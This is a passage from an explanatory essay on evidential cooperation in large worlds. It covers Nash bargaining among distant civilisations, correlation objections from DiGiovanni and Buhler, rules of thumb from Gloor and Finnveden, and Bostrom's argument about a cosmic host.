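The maximum is at about x = 1.85. Alice spends 1.85 of her 10 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends 3.15 of his 5 on hers. Alice ends up with 11.3 and Bob with 3.85. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand wouldn't change the division, so the solution doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

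Several sets of plausible conditions lead to Nash's solution. One set requires that no possible gain goes unused, that the units of utility and the players' names make no difference, and that if some players' payoffs were fixed and the rest bargained again, they would reach the same result. Treutlein also considered the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each player's gain proportional to the most she could have gained. His searches found more than ten times as many papers for Nash's solution, but he admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of this. He has a better argument, which is that multiplying the gains is so simple that many civilisations would probably discover it first. He bases this on psychological plausibility, and no theorem supports it.

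### What uncertainty does to the gains

Alice and Bob know each other's values and resources. In Treutlein's fuller model, each player is a civilisation whose type is defined by its values and circumstances. Each knows its own type but has only probabilities for the others' types. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also include doubts about whether the others are superrational, or similar enough for their decisions to correlate.

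Suppose there are two types with different goals, and resources have square-root returns, as in the earlier example of the monarchs and their steel. Let q be the probability that a civilisation gives to any other civilisation being of the other type. If all civilisations spend a share s of their resources on the other type's goals, the expected benefit from each of the others is

(1 − q)√(1 − s) + q√s

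Choosing s to maximise this gives the following results.

| Probability of the other type (q) | Share spent on the other type (s) | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Halving the probability from a half to a quarter cuts the gain to about an eighth, because each civilisation is less likely to meet a partner and each partner also gives less. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, the gain falls more slowly because the first resources spent on a neglected goal are extremely valuable.

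The model also needs an account of why cooperation is rational. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her action while the others keep theirs fixed, so each civilisation serves itself. Treutlein instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about what all the players will do in which each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example, provided the players are almost certain their choices will match.

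Treutlein proves that any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Nash's bargaining solution therefore qualifies, but so does every other figure that would leave both Alice and Bob better off. The theorem shows that cooperation is consistent with rational choice, but it does not determine which form of cooperation to expect, so the argument still depends on a focal point.

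Two further problems make the focal point less certain. It is unclear what the disagreement point should be when there are no negotiations that could fail, and choosing a different one would change the solution. Some cooperators might also do better by forming a smaller group. If two players' cooperation harms a third, there may be no arrangement that makes everyone better off than they would be without cooperation and gives no group a reason to leave. Treutlein suggests another disagreement point that guarantees a stable arrangement, but distant civilisations would also have to settle on that point.

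### Shared and private concerns

A cooperator can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing policies that are good under many weights. Oesterheld's main proposal is to favour universal concerns over idiosyncratic ones. Universal concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, are shared by many value systems. Idiosyncratic concerns, such as loyalty to a particular nation, belong to one agent, group or place.

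Suppose ten agents each give half their concern to a shared good and half to a private one. A unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.5 to each agent, or 5 in total, which is ten times the 0.5 gained by spending it on one agent's private good.

Suppose ten agents each have one unit to spend, and each values a unit spent on her own private good at 0.6 and a unit anyone spends on a shared good at 0.4. An agent who considered only her own spending would choose the private good. If all ten did so, each would get 0.6, but if they all chose the shared good, each would get 4. Choosing the shared good can be better even if the agents are quite wrong about each other's values. If only three of the ten valued the shared good, a unit spent on it would still be worth 1.2 in total, twice as much as a unit spent on a private good.

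Oesterheld mentions several exceptions. People may care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches a certain level, so private goods should come first when returns to them diminish quickly. An agent who cares only about her private good would lose if everyone switched to the shared one, going from 1 to 0 in the example, and by Treutlein's standard she should refuse to take part. Loyalties can also cancel out. Many people like Marxism, Islam or the United States, but many others dislike them, so it isn't clear that promoting any of these would increase the compromise utility function.

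Oesterheld recommends promoting the moral foundations of care and fairness over those of loyalty, authority and sanctity, using the terms of moral foundations theory. He cites Joshua Greene's observation that American conservatives respect their own tribe's authorities but have little respect for the United Nations, and approve when Iranians protest against their government. Strengthening loyalty in the "wrong" society could therefore be bad even by the standards of people who value loyalty.

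This argument applies only when the value has a particular object. A conservative might want children everywhere to respect their parents, including extraterrestrial parents she would disagree with. Fairness isn't fully universal either, since progressives and libertarians may disagree about whether large differences in wealth or redistribution is unfair.

### Moderation, truces and delay

A helper can sometimes tell that someone's values are extreme without knowing the average. Utilitarians care only about welfare, while most cooperators presumably care about other things too. Oesterheld, who is mostly a utilitarian, concludes that it would be good to persuade utilitarians to give other concerns some weight, though he isn't sure which concerns or how much.

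Small steps require the least knowledge of other cooperators' values. If someone puts all her weight on welfare, moving to 95 per cent brings her closer to the cooperators' average as long as that average is below 97.5 per cent. Moving to 50 per cent might take her much too far. She also has to put the other 5 per cent on something that other cooperators want.

ECL also gives agents a reason not to promote their own values at the expense of other cooperators' values. Suppose someone cares more about suffering than most cooperators do, and lives in a civilisation whose concern for suffering is average. Her decision to campaign for people to care more about suffering and less about nature may be evidence that nature lovers elsewhere are campaigning for the opposite. If so, their efforts offset hers and both sides waste resources. Oesterheld makes an exception for a civilisation whose values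 are far from the average among cooperators, where moving those values closer to the average may help.

Helping opponents on Earth cooperate requires even less knowledge. Suppose two groups with equally common values face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other group gets 0. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so an outsider who practises ECL has a reason to persuade either group to cooperate, even if she doesn't care about their dispute.

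Someone who can persuade only one of two groups to cooperate needs to compare the total outcomes first, because in some dilemmas one-sided cooperation is worse overall than mutual defection. If one of the groups itself adopts ECL, it should cooperate in a single encounter. In repeated encounters, it may sometimes have to punish defection so that the other group can't keep taking advantage of it.

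Other policies leave the details to better-informed successors. Oesterheld recommends studying cooperators' values, spreading the idea of ECL and making sure that future AI systems reason well about cooperation. A helper can do these things without knowing what the compromise utility function contains, provided that someone eventually finds out and still wants to act on it.

Finnveden agrees that future agents will be better able to apply ECL, because they will know more about other value systems and will have to decide what to do with large parts of the universe. But he warns that learning too much too early can be harmful. If they find out what distant agents have chosen before committing to cooperate, they may lose their reason to do so, like the player who has heard from the postal worker.

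### Do we correlate mainly with our allies?

All these policies assume that an agent's choice is evidence about what agents with different values will choose. DiGiovanni objects that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values, which could undermine all of the policies. He thinks this objection probably applies to advanced superintelligences too.

If he is right, even avoiding a tug-of-war could be a mistake. An agent's decision to stop campaigning would be evidence that her allies elsewhere had stopped, while her opponents might carry on.

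Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case in more detail, though he considers DiGiovanni's version better. He imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career preventing suffering on a vast scale and then hears about ECL. ECL should change her plans only if some agents whose decisions are linked to hers have different values, and she can find out what those values are, how common they are and how to serve them. Buhler doubts that she can find these things out.

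1. Compatible decision theories aren't enough to link two agents' decisions. The agents must also process information in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence.
2. Such links are fragile. Alice's opinion of ECL may depend on her mood or on who explains it to her, so even her own decisions on two different days might not be linked.
3. Agents that meet all these conditions are most likely to do so because they have a common origin, just as animals that look and behave alike are usually related. They will therefore tend to share values too.
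4. Any linked agents with different values must have become linked by some narrow and unusual route, so their values are hard to predict.

Alice's counterparts therefore either want roughly what she wants or want something she can't identify. In either case, she should carry on as before. The fourth step is also a problem for trying to learn about cooperators from surveys and evolution, because even if Alice knew the values of superrational agents in general, the few whose decisions are linked to hers might not be typical.

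Buhler warns that when he wrote the essay in 2023, he stated these views more strongly than he held them. For simplicity, he also treats two agents' decisions as either linked or not, whereas the usual argument for ECL relies on a very large number of weak correlations.

The fragility of links doesn't by itself favour allies, because if a change of mood can break Alice's link with herself tomorrow, it can also break her links with distant allies. The case for favouring allies depends on how much more strongly she correlates with them than with others, so it depends on the third step. That step is plausible for near-copies, which share both her way of thinking and her values, but less obvious for the much larger number of agents that resemble her only slightly.

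The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, by Lukas Gloor, suggests another reply. Whether two agents face similar decisions depends on how abstractly they think about those decisions. Few aliens have to choose between Alice's possible careers, but many may have to decide whether to adopt a general policy of cooperation, and that question looks much the same whatever they value.

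However, someone can accept the general policy and still find reasons to serve her own values in each particular case. Finnveden finds two opposing points plausible. The argument for ECL is the same for people with different values, but a particular decision may mostly be evidence about people in very similar situations, and shared values may be part of that similarity. He guesses that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with other human values as about people who share his, so he would care at least 10 per cent as much about their values as about his own.

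If the correlation were 10 per cent as strong as it is among allies, two equally common value systems in the square-root model would have very little to trade. Each civilisation would devote about 1 per cent of its resources to the other's values and gain about half a per cent. But the agent who can provide 100 for others by giving up 1 should still do so, because she can expect 10 in return. This favour would stop being worthwhile only if the correlation fell below 1 per cent of its strength among allies.

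DiGiovanni's argument therefore matters most for compromises that require a large sacrifice and least for favours that require very little. Buhler doubts that Alice can find any obvious favours of the second kind, and thinks she is more likely to sacrifice her own goals for nothing. That seems too pessimistic, because some actions, such as helping opponents avoid a destructive conflict, require little knowledge of distant values. In a later note, DiGiovanni says his argument basically holds up, with some disclaimers, but that he considers other topics more important.

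### From a formula to rules of thumb

Nobody can calculate the compromise utility function for every decision, so the Center on Long-Term Risk post recommends simple rules that approximate it. One rule is to benefit other cooperators' values when this does a lot of good for little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains. The rule is good advice even for people who reject ECL, but it achieves far less than a full compromise could.

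Gloor considers two ways for agents to gain more. They can work on priorities that several value systems share, or on whatever they are unusually well placed to do. Working on a shared priority is safer because it also serves the agent's own values. Using a special advantage might mean doing something neutral or even bad by her own values, so she needs more confidence that ECL works.

He also considers a rule of helping mainly the value systems one already knows. If everyone followed it, civilisations full of completely alien values would help the values they knew. He thinks this sounds reasonable and efficient. Helpers would have much less to learn, but a value system that few agents besides its supporters understood would receive little help.

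The policy of favouring universal concerns has a similar weakness. Gloor illustrates it with two invented groups, Straightforwardists, who share most of their priorities with the majority, and Complicatedists, who don't. A Straightforwardist may decide that the crude rule of doing whatever benefits the most value systems is good enough, without noticing that she likes it because it favours her. A Complicatedist may devote herself to protecting obscure minorities for an equally selfish reason. Both are superrationalizing, so neither can assume that others will follow the rule she claims to follow.

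If all cooperators always chose the popular cause, some value systems would predictably lose, even if each act increased the compromise utility function. Gloor therefore wants rules that, if everyone followed them carefully, would give every value system an equal gain, adjusted for how common and powerful its supporters are. Someone with a rare chance to do a great deal for values that are usually hard to benefit should take it. He admits that humans may not be able to get the details right enough to gain anything.

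Finnveden focuses more on which present priorities ECL would change. He thinks people who want to promote a particular set of values across the universe should care somewhat less about whether their side wins. He sees the clearest opportunity for cooperation on Earth between people who mainly want to create a very good future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering, since both groups already think about ECL in similar ways.

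He also describes a case where ignorance of distant values would favour reducing suffering. Suppose that for every agent who shares someone's detailed vision of a good future, ten share her view of what suffering is, but the decisions of those ten correlate with hers half as strongly on average. Work against suffering would then become five times as valuable. Many of his other adjustments are small. For instance, human extinction would be slightly less bad if aliens would use some of the space that humanity left empty, but he doubts that this would halve the value of preventing extinction.

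Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* gives more weight to whoever already has power. He argues that if agents far more advanced than humans have established norms, we may have moral and practical reasons to build AI that respects those norms, and it would be unwise to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences. This argument depends less on correlated decisions than ECL does, so DiGiovanni's argument weakens it less. But humans know no more about the norms of a cosmic host than about the values of distant cooperators. Bostrom recommends humility, which allows an AI to learn those norms before acting on them.
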